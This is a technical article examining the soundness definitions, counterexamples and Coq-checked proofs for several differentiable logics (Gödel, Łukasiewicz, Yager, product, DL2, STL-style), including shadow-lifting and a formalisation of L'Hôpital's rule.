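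For a formula built from comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", ordinary truth is easy to compute by checking each comparison and applying the truth tables. Earlier soundness proofs, including the one by Fischer and colleagues for DL2, compared a formula's numerical value with the result of this check. Ślusarz and colleagues wanted a definition of soundness that also covered quantifiers, but no such routine check exists for formulas about all real vectors. They therefore compared the numerical value with provability in LJ, a proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s.

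LJ works with sequents. The sequent $\Gamma \vdash e$ means that the formula $e$ follows from the assumptions in $\Gamma$, and each rule leads from sequents above a line to a sequent below it. Two of the rules are:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e_1 \qquad \Gamma \vdash e_2}{\Gamma \vdash e_1 \wedge e_2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma, e_1 \vdash e_2}{\Gamma \vdash e_1 \Rightarrow e_2}$$

One proves a conjunction by proving both halves, and an implication by adding its premise to the assumptions and proving its conclusion. A formula is provable, written $\vdash e$, if the rules derive it from no assumptions. LJ captures intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than ordinary logic: proving "p or not p" requires a proof of p or a proof of not p. The rules contain no arithmetic, so Ślusarz and colleagues added an oracle that decides whether a comparison between any two real numbers holds.

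A logic $L$ is then sound if, for every well-typed formula $e$,

$$[\![ e ]\!]_L = [\![ \top ]\!]_L \ \Longrightarrow\ \vdash e$$

where $[\![ \top ]\!]_L$ is the value of the constant True, the top of the truth domain. This is 1 in the fuzzy logics and 0 in DL2. The logic is complete if the implication also holds in the other direction, so that every provable formula has the top value.

Ślusarz and colleagues concluded that Gödel's logic is sound but not complete, and showed the incompleteness with the formula "not (5 ≤ 3)". LDL gives ≤ this value in the fuzzy logics:

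$$[\![ r_1 \le r_2 ]\!] = 1 - \max\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{r_1 + r_2},\ 0\right)$$

For 5 ≤ 3 the fraction is 2/8, so the value is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and the negation has the value 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. But LJ proves the negation. The oracle derives a contradiction from the assumption 5 ≤ 3, and the rule for negation then gives "not (5 ≤ 3)". A provable formula therefore has the value 0.25 instead of 1. The same happens in the other fuzzy logics that negate $a$ as $1 - a$.

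In this example the false comparison even has a higher value than its true negation. Soundness allows this because it guarantees truth only for formulas whose value is exactly 1, not for those with a fuzzy value of 0.75 or 0.99.

The printed list of LJ rules has two flaws. First, it has no rule for "or", so it cannot be used to prove "3 ≤ 5 or 5 ≤ 3", although this formula is true and has the value 1 in Gödel's logic. Read literally, the list therefore makes Gödel's logic unsound. This is probably an oversight, since Gentzen's system does have rules for "or". Second, the printed rules for negation prove too much. They allow two formulas to the right of $\vdash$, which LJ does not, and they can be used to derive $e$ from "not not $e$", which is not valid in intuitionistic logic.

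### The 2024 definition: agreement with ordinary truth

Affeldt and colleagues returned to ordinary truth. Their core language has no quantifiers, so the truth tables suffice again. They call a logic sound if, for every formula $e$ and for $b$ equal to True or False,

$$[\![ e ]\!]_{DL} = [\![ b ]\!]_{DL} \ \Longrightarrow\ [\![ e ]\!]_B = b$$

Here $[\![ e ]\!]_B$ is the ordinary truth value of $e$. A formula with the top value must be true, and a formula with the bottom value must be false.

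Replacing provability with truth makes little difference for the remaining formulas. They contain no quantifiers or unknowns, so the oracle settles every comparison, and LJ with its full set of rules proves exactly the true formulas. Losing the quantifiers matters more, because the 2023 theorem for Gödel's logic was supposed to cover formulas that begin "for all $\mathbf{x}$", and the 2024 theorem does not cover them.

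The condition on the bottom value is new in the definition, but the 2023 proof already relied on it. If "not $e$" has the value 1 in Gödel's logic, then $e$ has the value 0. Concluding that "not $e$" is true therefore requires knowing that formulas with the value 0 are false. For this reason, the 2023 proof for Gödel's logic established together that formulas with the value 1 are provable and that formulas with the value 0 lead to a contradiction.

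The Coq proofs for Gödel's logic and product logic work by induction on the way a formula is built. Suppose "$p$ or $q$" has the value 1. In Gödel's logic this value is the larger of the two parts' values, so one of the parts must have the value 1. The induction hypothesis then makes that part true, and the disjunction is true as well. In product logic the disjunction is

$$a + b - ab = 1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

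which equals 1 only if $a$ or $b$ does. Such a fact, which goes from the value of a compound formula back to the values of its parts, is called an inversion lemma. The rest of the argument is much the same in every logic, so the inversion lemmas decide whether it works.

### Yager's logic and the argument by analogy

The paper by Ślusarz and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a conference held in June 2023. According to its text, all the fuzzy logics except Łukasiewicz's are sound, with proofs that follow the same scheme as the one for Gödel's, but its summary table has "yes" for all of them. In October Ślusarz and colleagues posted a revised version, in which the text also makes an exception for Yager's logic and the table has "no" for both Łukasiewicz's and Yager's. The 2024 paper agrees with this correction. The last column of the following table gives the value of the false formula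 "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3".

| Logic | Sound? Text, June 2023 | Table, June 2023 | Coq paper, 2024 | "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | no proof | yes | no | 1 |
| Yager ($p = 2$ in the example) | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Product | yes | yes | yes | 0.94 |
| DL2 | yes, without negation and implication | yes | yes, without negation | −4 |
| STL-style | no | no | yes, without negation | −2 |

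In Łukasiewicz's logic "or" adds the values and caps the sum at 1. Each half of the formula has the value 0.75, so the whole has the value

$$\min(0.75 + 0.75,\ 1) = 1$$

A false formula has the top value, and the logic is unsound. The inversion lemma fails here, since the disjunction has the value 1 although neither part does. Yager's logic with $p = 2$ gives

$$\min\left((0.75^2 + 0.75^2)^{1/2},\ 1\right) = \min(1.06\ldots,\ 1) = 1$$

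With a larger $p$, the failure takes more copies but still occurs. For $n$ copies of 5 ≤ 3, the value before the cap is $0.75 \cdot n^{1/p}$, which reaches 1 when $n$ is at least $(4/3)^p$. For $p = 10$, this takes 18 copies. In product logic, $n$ copies have the value $1 - 0.25^n$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The same problem arises when the comparisons differ. If a network is required to have output $y$ or output $z$ at most 3, and both are 5, the Łukasiewicz value is already 1. The loss is then at its minimum and its slope is zero, so training on this requirement would stop even though neither output meets it.

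Affeldt and colleagues explain that many of the paper proofs were so similar that it was easy to miss an exception. They had tried to prove soundness for Yager's logic by analogy with the other fuzzy logics. But Yager's logic with $p = 1$ is Łukasiewicz's logic, so a proof for every $p \ge 1$ would have covered the one logic for which the proof failed, according to the June text. They credit the Coq work with revealing this kind of error. That work had begun by April 2023, so it may also have led to the October correction.

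In the June text, Ślusarz and colleagues also misidentified the source of the problem in Łukasiewicz's logic. They wrote that their proof would work if they removed either negation or implication from the language, because a Łukasiewicz implication has the value 1 whenever its premise has no higher value than its conclusion. This does give some false formulas the value 1. In "if not (5 ≤ 3), then 5 ≤ 3", the premise is true with the value 0.25 and the conclusion is false with the value 0.75, so the whole formula is false but has the value 1. Removing negation or implication would exclude that formula, but not "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3", which is also false and has the value 1.

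The October revision corrects the verdict but not the whole argument. The soundness proofs in Ślusarz and colleagues' appendix have no case for "or", the connective that fails in this example. Another appendix still calls Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics sound for a limited syntax, which can be correct only if that syntax leaves out their form of "or".

Łukasiewicz's logic can also give a true formula the bottom value. The conjunction of "not (5 ≤ 3)" with itself is true, but its value is max(0.25 + 0.25 − 1, 0) = 0. The logic therefore violates both halves of the 2024 definition.

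### Fitting comparisons between 0 and 1

Another error was in the formula for ≤. A fuzzy truth value must lie between 0 and 1, but the difference between two real numbers can be any real number, so LDL had to scale the difference. Affeldt and colleagues write that they had not proved the scaling correct because it had seemed obvious. The mistake was found in Coq, where the soundness proofs depend on this range.

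The June formula works for positive numbers, but not when negative ones are allowed:

| Comparison | Ordinary truth | Fraction $(r_1 - r_2)/(r_1 + r_2)$ | Value by the June 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ≤ 3 | false | 2/8 | 0.75 |
| 3 ≤ −1 | false | 4/2 | −1 |
| 1 ≤ −1 | false | 2/0 | undefined |
| −1 ≤ −3 | false | 2/(−4) | 1 |
| −1 ≤ 0 | true | (−1)/(−1) | 0 |

The value −1 for 3 ≤ −1 lies outside the truth domain. It contradicts a theorem in the same paper that Ślusarz and colleagues call type soundness, which implies that every formula's value lies in the truth domain of its logic. In product logic, it also gives the conjunction of 3 ≤ −1 with itself the top value, (−1) × (−1) = 1, although both halves are false. The inversion lemma for products, that a product equals 1 only if every factor does, depends on all factors lying between 0 and 1.

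The formula printed in the 2024 paper replaces any negative result with 0. When $r_1 = -r_2$, the denominator is zero, so the formula instead gives 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not. With these changes, 3 ≤ −1 and 1 ≤ −1 both have the value 0, and every value lies between 0 and 1.

A formula can keep its values in the right range and still be unsound. The 2024 formula seems to keep the June fraction, and if so, it still gives the false comparison −1 ≤ −3 the value 1 and the true comparison −1 ≤ 0 the value 0. Either example would refute the soundness theorems for Gödel's logic and product logic, which Affeldt and colleagues state for all formulas. Since Coq accepted those theorems, the checked definition must differ from this formula, unless the theorems carry a restriction that the paper leaves out. Dividing by $|r_1 + r_2|$ instead of $r_1 + r_2$ would be enough to correct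 the formula. The fraction would then be positive exactly when $r_1$ is greater than $r_2$, so the value would be 1 exactly when the comparison holds. Then −1 ≤ −3 would have the value 0.5 and −1 ≤ 0 would have the value 1.

Two other versions of the comparisons have been published. In October 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues gave formulas that use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. But they kept the old example in which 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, which comes from the fraction, not from tanh. The Rocq files evidently use a fraction too, at least for equality, because Affeldt and colleagues prove that 1 = 2 has the value 2/3, and tanh of a nonzero whole number is always irrational.

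The 2026 paper also prints a different special case, in which any comparison with $r_1 = -r_2$ has the value 1. Taken literally, this would make both 1 = −1 and 1 ≤ −1 completely true. Of the two versions, only the 2024 one fits a soundness theorem.

### Choosing where truth begins

For DL2 and the STL-style logic, it was hard to find a suitable statement to prove. The 2024 definition refers to the values of True and False, which in the fuzzy logics are the ends of the interval from 0 to 1. Ordinary formulas can reach these ends; for instance, 3 = 3 has the value 1. The truth domain of the STL-style logic, however, is the whole real line, which has no ends.

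One remedy is to add −∞ and +∞ as the values of False and True, but this makes soundness vacuous for formulas that don't contain those constants. A comparison in the STL-style logic has the value $r_2 - r_1$ or $-|r_2 - r_1|$, which is always finite, and the connectives keep finite values finite. No such formula can therefore have the value +∞ or −∞, and the statement "every formula with the value +∞ is true" holds only because there are no formulas to check. Ślusarz and colleagues had already noticed this in 2023. They considered giving comparisons the value +∞ for equal numbers and −∞ for unequal ones, but this would have destroyed the continuity and smoothness for which Varnai and Dimarogonas designed the logic. They concluded that the STL-style logic is neither sound nor complete.

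The other remedy is to divide the line at 0, so that one half counts as true and the other as false, and 0 itself must then go on one side. In the STL-style logic, 3 = 3 has the value 0, which is the highest value an equality can have, so 0 must count as true for any equality to count as true. But negation changes the sign, and −0 is 0, so the false formula "not (3 = 3)" also has the value 0 and counts as true.

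Comparisons with ≤ show where the conflict comes from. The value of $r_1 \le r_2$ is $r_2 - r_1$, so its negation has the value $r_1 - r_2$, which is also the value of $r_2 \le r_1$. The logic therefore gives "5 is not at most $y$" and "$y$ is at most 5" the same numerical value. The two statements have the same truth value for every $y$ except 5, where the first is false and the second is true.

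Affeldt and colleagues also considered removing 0 from the truth domain. They rejected this because it complicates the meaning of comparisons and leaves the resulting function without a derivative at one point, which damages shadow-lifting. They report that Coq was rewarding to use at this stage because they could try different statements of soundness and see the effect on the proofs. They proved three versions for the STL-style logic, including the vacuous one, which they left out of the paper.

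### Soundness without negation

The version they settled on counts every value from 0 upward as true and every negative value as false, and it leaves out negation. In simplified notation it reads:

```
Definition is_stl b x := if b then x >= 0 else x < 0.

Lemma stl_soundness (e : expr (Bool undef)) b :
  is_stl b (stl_value e) -> truth e = b.
```

The definition gives the condition for a number `x` to count as the truth value `b`. By the lemma, if the value of `e` counts as `b`, the ordinary truth value of `e` is `b`. The flag `undef` in the type of `e` excludes negation.

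The proof again goes by induction, and its most interesting cases are "and" and "or". The STL-style conjunction is a complicated weighted average, but the inversion lemmas depend only on its sign. If the smallest conjunct is negative, the formula averages only negative terms, so the result is negative. If the smallest conjunct is 0, the result is 0, and if it is positive, the result is a weighted average of positive numbers. The conjunction is therefore at least 0 exactly when all its conjuncts are. With this fact the induction step is short:

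- If the conjunction is at least 0, every conjunct is at least 0. By the induction hypothesis every conjunct is true, so the conjunction is true.
- If the conjunction is negative, some conjunct is negative. By the induction hypothesis that conjunct is false, so the conjunction is false.

For "or" the roles are reversed, and a disjunction is at least 0 exactly when at least one of its parts is.

A plain average would fail this test. The two parts of "5 ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ 100" have the values −2 and 100. Their average is 49, which counts as true, while the STL-style conjunction is about −2.

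The soundness statement for DL2 is of the same kind, with 0 as true and every negative value as false. Its Coq proof essentially repeats Fischer and colleagues' proof for the original logic, using the same facts about when a sum or a product is zero. Affeldt and colleagues describe their theorem for the STL-style logic as the first soundness proof for any fragment of it.

These theorems are stronger than those for Gödel's logic and product logic. Every real number is either negative or at least 0, so the theorems cover every formula in the fragment, and none has an undecided value like 0.75 in the fuzzy logics. They also imply completeness, meaning that every true formula has a value of at least 0, because a negative value would make the formula false.

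Soundness requires only that the constant True be at least 0 and False be negative, so the version with only real numbers could use −5 for False instead of −1. Affeldt and colleagues proved soundness for DL2 and the STL-style logic both in that version and in the one with infinities. The infinities no longer make the theorem vacuous, because any value of at least 0 counts as true, not just +∞. They do complicate the later work on derivatives, which includes filling a gap in the published proof of shadow-lifting for the STL-style logic.

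### What the fragment can express

Without negation, one can still combine the comparisons = and ≤ with "and" and "or". This is enough to express the output half of the robustness requirement, a single comparison between a distance and δ. Affeldt and colleagues cite robustness as an example of what their theorem covers. One cannot write $r_1 \ne r_2$ or $r_1 < r_2$, because both are negated comparisons.

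The full robustness requirement contains an implication, and the usual translation of an implication uses negation. For a given input $\mathbf{x}$, let $d$ be its distance from $\mathbf{v}$ and $d'$ the distance between the two outputs. The requirement is that if $d \le \varepsilon$ then $d' \le \delta$, or in other words

$$\neg(d \le \varepsilon) \ \vee\ d' \le \delta$$

Replacing the negated comparison with $\varepsilon \le d$ brings the formula into the fragment and leaves its STL-style value unchanged. The new formula is slightly weaker because it no longer restricts inputs at a distance of exactly ε. Someone who needs to cover those inputs can choose a slightly larger ε.

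The full STL-style logic satisfies a weaker form of soundness, in which positive values count as true, negative values count as false and 0 counts as neither. Negation then causes no difficulty, since it swaps positive and negative values, and the sign argument for "and" and "or" still works. However, 3 = 3 has the value 0, so it never counts as true. In 2026 Affeldt and colleagues describe truth and falsity in the STL-style logic this way, with 0 in neither interval. In 2024 they had named an "approximate 0" as one approach to negation that they might try next.

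The 2024 theorems also depend on that year's definitions of the connectives. In 2026, Łukasiewicz's capped sum became the definition of ⊕ instead of ∨. The counterexample "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" now applies to ⊕, so the logic is still unsound.

The revision has a larger effect on Gödel's logic and product logic. Their negation used to be $1 - a$, but in 2026 Affeldt and colleagues switched to the negation traditionally used for these logics, which is 1 if $a = 0$ and 0 otherwise. Since 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, "not (5 ≤ 3)" now has the value 0 although it is true, and "not not (5 ≤ 3)" has the value 1 although it is false. With the new negation, neither logic is sound under the 2024 definition of soundness.

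DL2 gained an implication in 2026, with the value $-\max(a - b, 0)$ for "if $p$ then $q$", where $a$ and $b$ are the values of $p$ and $q$. Consider the formula

$$(5 \le 4 \Rightarrow 5 \le 3) \Rightarrow 5 \le 4$$

The comparisons 5 ≤ 4 and 5 ≤ 3 have the values −1 and −2, so the implication in brackets has the value −1. The conclusion has the same value, so the whole formula has the value 0, which counts as true. In ordinary logic the bracket is true, because its premise is false, and the conclusion is false, so the whole formula is false. The 2026 paper describes DL2 as "adequate relative to the Boolean Logic", its new name for this kind of soundness, but that can hold only for formulas without the new implication. The paper's summary of results replaces the earlier column for agreement with ordinary truth with one for sound proof calculi, whose rules are designed to fit the numerical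 values of each logic.

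## Shadow-lifting, from a proof sketch to a complete proof

A sound logic can still be hard to train with. Gödel's logic is sound under the 2024 definition, but its conjunction is the minimum, which often stays the same when the network improves. For example, if two requirements both have the value 0.4 and an update raises the first to 0.5 without changing the second, the minimum is still 0.4.

Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. Their robot learned by trying random variations of its controller and adjusting the controller towards those that scored best. Under the minimum, a variation that improved half of the task could score the same as one that improved nothing. The minimum also causes a problem for gradient descent, because it has no derivative where its two values are equal. Lowering one of them by 0.1 lowers the minimum by 0.1, while raising it has no effect.

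*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), which compares scoring rules for robot tasks, informally describes shadow-lifting as the score increasing when the robot makes partial progress towards the specification. To turn this into a theorem, one has to choose the values of the conjuncts at which it should hold, and the papers on differentiable logics differ on those values.

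### Equal values or any values

Varnai and Dimarogonas ask for credit at ties. Their definition sets all the conjuncts to the same number $p$ and requires, for every $p \neq 0$ and every position $i$,

$$\left.\frac{\partial\, \text{and}(a_1, \dots, a_M)}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a_1 = \dots = a_M = p} > 0$$

In 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues kept the inequality but required it for every list of nonzero values, whether or not the values were equal. In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues went back to equal values. Their Coq definition sets every conjunct to $p$, but their printed definition sets only the other conjuncts to $p$ and leaves the value of the $i$th open. With two conjuncts, fixing the one other conjunct restricts almost nothing, so the printed definition is practically the one from 2023.

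The definitions exclude zero because Varnai and Dimarogonas found that no sound, idempotent conjunction can be smooth there. If one conjunct is 0 and the other is positive, the conjunction has to be 0, since its sign must change when the first conjunct changes sign. Raising one of two zeros therefore leaves the conjunction at 0. But by idempotence the conjunction of $h$ and $h$ is $h$, so raising both zeros to $h$ must raise the conjunction to $h$. If the conjunction were smooth, then for a small $h$ this increase would be roughly the sum of the increases from raising each zero separately, which are both 0. The STL-style conjunction is not smooth at this point. With its parameter ν at 1, lowering one of two zeros by a small amount lowers the conjunction by about 0.83 of that amount, while raising one of them has no effect.

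### The Coq definition and the simple cases

MathComp-Analysis had derivatives but no theory of partial derivatives, so Affeldt and colleagues had to define them. Write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The partial derivative of $f$ at a list $\mathbf{a}$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}(\mathbf{a}) = \lim_{\substack{h \to 0 \\ h \neq 0}} \frac{f(\mathbf{a} + h\,\mathbf{u}_i) - f(\mathbf{a})}{h}$$

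The step $h$ may be positive or negative, and the limit exists only if steps in both directions lead to the same number. With this in place, shadow-lifting takes two lines, given here in simplified notation:

```
Definition shadow_lifting f :=
  forall p i, p > 0 -> ('d f '/d i) (const_mx p) > 0.
```

Here `f` is a function of a row of one or more real numbers. `const_mx p` is the row whose entries all equal `p`, and `'d f '/d i` is the partial derivative with respect to entry `i`. The condition `p > 0` is narrower than the written definition's $p \neq 0$, and the difference matters for two of the logics.

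In DL2, conjunction is a sum, so raising one term by $h$ raises the sum by $h$, and the derivative is 1. In product logic, when all $M + 1$ factors equal $p$, raising one of them to $p + h$ changes the product from $p^{M+1}$ to $p^M(p + h)$. The difference is $p^M h$, so the derivative is $p^M$. The table gives the derivatives for all six logics when there are at least two conjuncts.

| Logic | Derivative for $M + 1$ conjuncts, all equal to $p$ | Shadow-lifting |
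|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1 | yes |
| Product | $p^M$ | yes |
| STL-style | $1/(M + 1)$ | yes |
| Gödel | none (0 for steps up, 1 for steps down) | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 if $p < M/(M + 1)$, 1 if $p$ is between that and 1 | no |
| Yager | 0 if $p$ is small, positive if $p$ is just below 1 | no |

Affeldt and colleagues proved the three positive results in Coq. They noted in 2026 that the failures rest on arguments on paper, and they attribute the failures to the use of minimum and maximum, which makes the conjunctions non-differentiable at some points. This explains the failure in Gödel's logic. In Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics, the more serious obstacle is the region where the conjunction is constantly 0. For example, two conjuncts at 0.2 have a conjunction of 0 in Łukasiewicz's logic, and also in Yager's with its parameter at 2. If one conjunct rises to 0.3, the conjunction is still 0, so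 the derivative exists at such a point but is 0.

A positive derivative can also be very small. With ten conjuncts at 0.5, the derivative in product logic is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, so improving one conjunct barely raises the value of the conjunction. In the STL-style logic the derivative is 0.1, and in DL2 it is 1 however many conjuncts there are. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that idempotence and commutativity determine the STL-style value. Where a conjunction is smooth and its conjuncts are equal, idempotence makes the partial derivatives add up to 1 and commutativity makes them equal to each other, so each of the ten is 0.1.

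Another result from the robot experiment suggests that shadow-lifting alone does not make a conjunction good for learning. Besides the minimum and their own conjunction, Varnai and Dimarogonas tested an older one that combines arithmetic and geometric means and has shadow-lifting. Learning with it found a feasible solution in 48% of runs without guidance, 28% with weak guidance and 92% with strong guidance, a lower rate than with the minimum in every case. They suspect that the older conjunction rewards increases too much, and that their learning method handles its jumps poorly.

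### Four limits for the STL-style conjunction

The STL-style conjunction has one formula for a positive minimum and another for a negative one. In each case the derivative requires a limit for steps up and a limit for steps down, so a complete proof needs four limits. Varnai and Dimarogonas worked out only the limit for steps up when the minimum is negative. They wrote that steps down could be handled in the same way, and left the positive case to the reader. In a short talk abstract, *Exploration of properties of differentiable logics through mechanisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues objected that the published proof sketches lacked detail and did not carry over directly to other logics.

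The calculation in the preprint of the 2020 paper uses the formula for a negative minimum. Affeldt and colleagues, however, say in both their 2024 and 2026 papers that the 2020 sketch treated a positive minimum and that they supplied the negative case. The Coq development proves the two cases separately, so it does not depend on which one the sketch covered.

To find the four limits, start with $M + 1$ conjuncts equal to $p$ and change the last one to $p + h$. In each case the quantity of interest is the quotient

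$$Q(h) = \frac{\text{and}(p, \dots, p, p + h) - p}{h}$$

The positive case is easier. The formula is a weighted average of $M$ copies of $p$ and one copy of $p + h$, so it exceeds $p$ by $h$ times the last conjunct's share of the total weight. $Q(h)$ is therefore that share. As $h$ tends to 0, the weights become equal and the share tends to $1/(M + 1)$, whether $h$ is positive or negative.

When $p$ is negative, the formula first replaces each conjunct with an exponential expression. For a step up, the smallest value is still $p$. The changed conjunct lies at the relative distance $x = h/p$ from it, so it has the weight $e^{\nu x}$ and enters the average as $p e^x$. The unchanged conjuncts have the weight 1 and enter as $p$. Subtracting $p$ and dividing by $h = px$ gives

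$$Q(h) = \frac{e^{\nu x}}{M + e^{\nu x}} \cdot \frac{e^x - 1}{x}$$

The first factor tends to $1/(M + 1)$ and the second to 1. This is the limit that Varnai and Dimarogonas wrote out.

For a step down, the changed conjunct becomes the smallest, so the reference point for all the distances moves along with $h$. Write $s = h/(p + h)$. The $M$ unchanged conjuncts now have the weight $e^{-\nu s}$ and enter as $(p + h)e^{-s}$, while the changed one has the weight 1 and enters as $p + h$. This gives

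$$Q(h) = \frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{M(p + h)e^{-s}e^{-\nu s} + (p + h)}{M e^{-\nu s} + 1} - p\right)$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the inner fraction by $e^{\nu s}$ and collecting terms turns this into a sum:

$$Q(h) = \frac{e^{\nu s}}{M + e^{\nu s}} + \frac{M}{M + e^{\nu s}} \cdot \frac{(p + h)e^{-s} - p}{h}$$

The first term tends to $1/(M + 1)$. The top and bottom of the last fraction both tend to 0, so Affeldt and colleagues use L'Hôpital's rule to find its limit. Under suitable conditions, such a fraction has the same limit as the derivative of the top divided by the derivative of the bottom. The derivative of the top is $h e^{-s}/(p + h)$, which tends to 0, and the derivative of the bottom is 1. The whole second term therefore tends to 0, leaving $1/(M + 1)$.

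All four limits agree, so the derivative exists. The parameter ν affects how quickly the quotient approaches its limit but not the limit itself, so the result holds for every positive ν. For two conjuncts at −1, with ν = 1, the quotients approach 1/2 from opposite sides:

| Step $h$ | Conjunction of −1 and −1 + $h$ | Quotient $Q(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.05438 | 0.544 |
| −0.01 | −1.00505 | 0.505 |
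| +0.01 | −0.99505 | 0.495 |
| +0.1 | −0.95480 | 0.452 |

Affeldt and colleagues criticise the 2020 proof for omitting to state that it needs L'Hôpital's rule. The rule is convenient but not necessary. If $F(h) = (p + h)e^{-s}$, then $F(0) = p$, and the difficult fraction is $(F(h) - F(0))/h$. Its limit is by definition the derivative of $F$ at 0, which is 0. The more substantial omission is the calculation for steps down. The method for steps up has to be changed for this case, because it relies on the smallest value staying at $p$.

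Affeldt and colleagues call the mathematics straightforward and high-school level, but the formal proof was much harder than those for the other logics. Their first attempt was about ten times as long as the proofs for DL2 and product logic.

### Formalising L'Hôpital's rule

MathComp-Analysis did not have L'Hôpital's rule, so Affeldt and colleagues had to prove it first. The version they describe in 2026 applies to two functions $f$ and $g$ that are differentiable on an open interval $(a, b)$, where $g'$ is never 0. If $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ both tend to 0 as $x$ approaches $a$ from the right, and $f'(x)/g'(x)$ tends to a number $l$, then $f(x)/g(x)$ also tends to $l$.

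They followed the proof in a textbook by Rudin, which depends on Cauchy's mean value theorem. For suitable functions on an interval from $x$ to $y$, this theorem provides a point $c$ in between at which

$$\frac{f'(c)}{g'(c)} = \frac{f(y) - f(x)}{g(y) - g(x)}$$

The library also lacked this theorem, but it had the ordinary mean value theorem and Rolle's theorem, from which one can derive it. By Rolle's theorem, if a function is continuous on an interval, differentiable inside it, and has equal values at both ends, then its derivative is 0 somewhere inside.

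To prove L'Hôpital's rule, take any number $q$ greater than $l$ and choose $r$ between them. Close enough to $a$, the ratio $f'/g'$ stays below $r$. By Cauchy's theorem, the ratio of differences on the right is then also below $r$ for any $x < y$ in that region. Keep $y$ fixed and let $x$ approach $a$. Both $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ tend to 0, so the ratio of differences tends to $f(y)/g(y)$, which is therefore at most $r$, and less than $q$. The same argument for numbers less than $l$ bounds the ratio from below.

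The last step requires $g(y)$ to be nonzero. The usual proof uses Rolle's theorem. If $g(y)$ were 0, $g$ would have equal values at $a$ and $y$, so $g'$ would be 0 somewhere between them, which the assumptions rule out. But the assumptions give only the limit of $g$ at $a$, not its value there. A function in Coq has a value at every real number, so $g(a)$ could be 5 even if $g(x)$ tends to 0 as $x$ approaches $a$ from the right, and Rolle's theorem would then not apply.

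Rudin's proof tacitly treats $f(a)$ and $g(a)$ as 0. The formal proof defines two new functions that equal 0 at $a$ and agree with $f$ and $g$ to the right of it, applies the argument to these, and transfers the result back. This works because a limit at $a$ does not depend on the value at $a$. For the same reason, Affeldt and colleagues had to state Cauchy's theorem with continuity only from inside the interval. Translating the usual phrase "continuous on $[a, b]$" directly into Coq would also have constrained the functions to the left of $a$ and to the right of $b$.

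The versions for left and two-sided limits follow from this one. Rudin's theorem also covers intervals that extend to infinity, ratios that tend to infinity, and functions $g$ that grow without bound. Affeldt and colleagues left these cases out because shadow-lifting does not need them.

### The condition `p > 0`

The Coq definition of shadow-lifting assumes that $p$ is positive, and so do the lemmas printed in both papers. This condition is right for product logic, whose truth values lie between 0 and 1. But DL2 has no positive truth values, so its printed lemma gives the derivative only at lists of numbers that can't be the truth values of DL2 formulas. The result still holds for DL2's actual truth values, because the derivative of a sum is 1 everywhere.

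The condition causes a more serious problem for the STL-style logic. The lemma for a negative minimum reads, in slightly simplified form:

```
Lemma shadowlifting_stl_and_lt0 (p : R) : p > 0 -> forall i,
  ('d stl_and_lt0 '/d i) (const_mx p) = M.+1%:R^-1.
```

The last expression is Coq's way of writing $1/(M + 1)$, and `stl_and_lt0` is the formula for a negative minimum. But with `p > 0`, the lemma applies this formula to lists of positive numbers, for which the conjunction uses the other formula. The lemma is true, but it doesn't give the derivative of the actual conjunction at any point.

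This should be easy to correct. The calculation above requires only that $p$ is not 0 and that the steps are smaller than the distance from $p$ to 0, so the same proof should go through with `p < 0`. Anyone who wants to cite the negative case as machine-checked should first check how `stl.v` states it. If the file has the same condition as the papers, the negative case that Affeldt and colleagues set out to supply still needs this small change.

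### Unequal values

At ties, the STL-style conjunction gives credit for any small improvement. Away from ties it sometimes takes credit away. With ν = 1, the conjunction of 1 and 3 is

$$\frac{1 + 3e^{-2}}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 1.238$$

If the second conjunct rises to 3.1, the conjunction falls to about 1.229. The partial derivative at (1, 3) is about −0.09, so the STL-style logic does not have shadow-lifting in the sense of the 2023 definition. Ślusarz and colleagues still say it does, citing Varnai and Dimarogonas, who had proved the property only for conjuncts with equal values.

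Affeldt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that one could drop the condition of equal values, and left this hypothesis for future work. The hypothesis is correct for DL2, because the derivative is always 1. It is also correct for product logic as long as no conjunct is 0, because the derivative is the product of the other conjuncts. The example above refutes it for the STL-style logic.

No choice of ν avoids the problem. If the smaller of two positive conjuncts is 1, their conjunction rises as the larger one increases to about $1 + 1.28/\nu$, then falls. The turning point is 2.28 for ν = 1 and 1.43 for ν = 3, the setting in the published experiments. A larger ν narrows the range in which increasing the larger conjunct raises the value of the conjunction.

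The fall follows from the other properties that Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted. Keep one conjunct at 1 and raise the other, $b$, from 1 upwards. By shadow-lifting, the conjunction at first rises above 1. Because it scales along with its inputs,

$$\text{and}(1, b) = b \cdot \text{and}(1/b,\ 1)$$

If $b$ is large, the right-hand side contains $\text{and}(1/b, 1)$, the conjunction of 1 with a number close to 0. The conjunction is never less than its smallest conjunct, and the two are equal when the smallest conjunct is 0. A smooth curve that touches a line without crossing it has the same slope as the line there, so near 0 the conjunction grows at the same rate as its smallest conjunct. This makes $\text{and}(1/b, 1)$ close to $1/b$, so $\text{and}(1, b)$ is close to 1. Since $\text{and}(1, b)$ rose above 1 for smaller $b$, it must fall back toward 1 as $b$ grows.

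When all the conjuncts are positive, every requirement already holds, so a small loss of credit hardly matters. It can matter more when one of them fails, as in the earlier example with one conjunct fixed at −1. With ν = 1, that conjunction peaks at about −0.828, when the other conjunct is about −0.12. If the other conjunct then rises to 0 and begins to count as true, the conjunction falls slightly, to −0.830. With ν = 3, the conjunction peaks much earlier, when the other conjunct is about −0.63.

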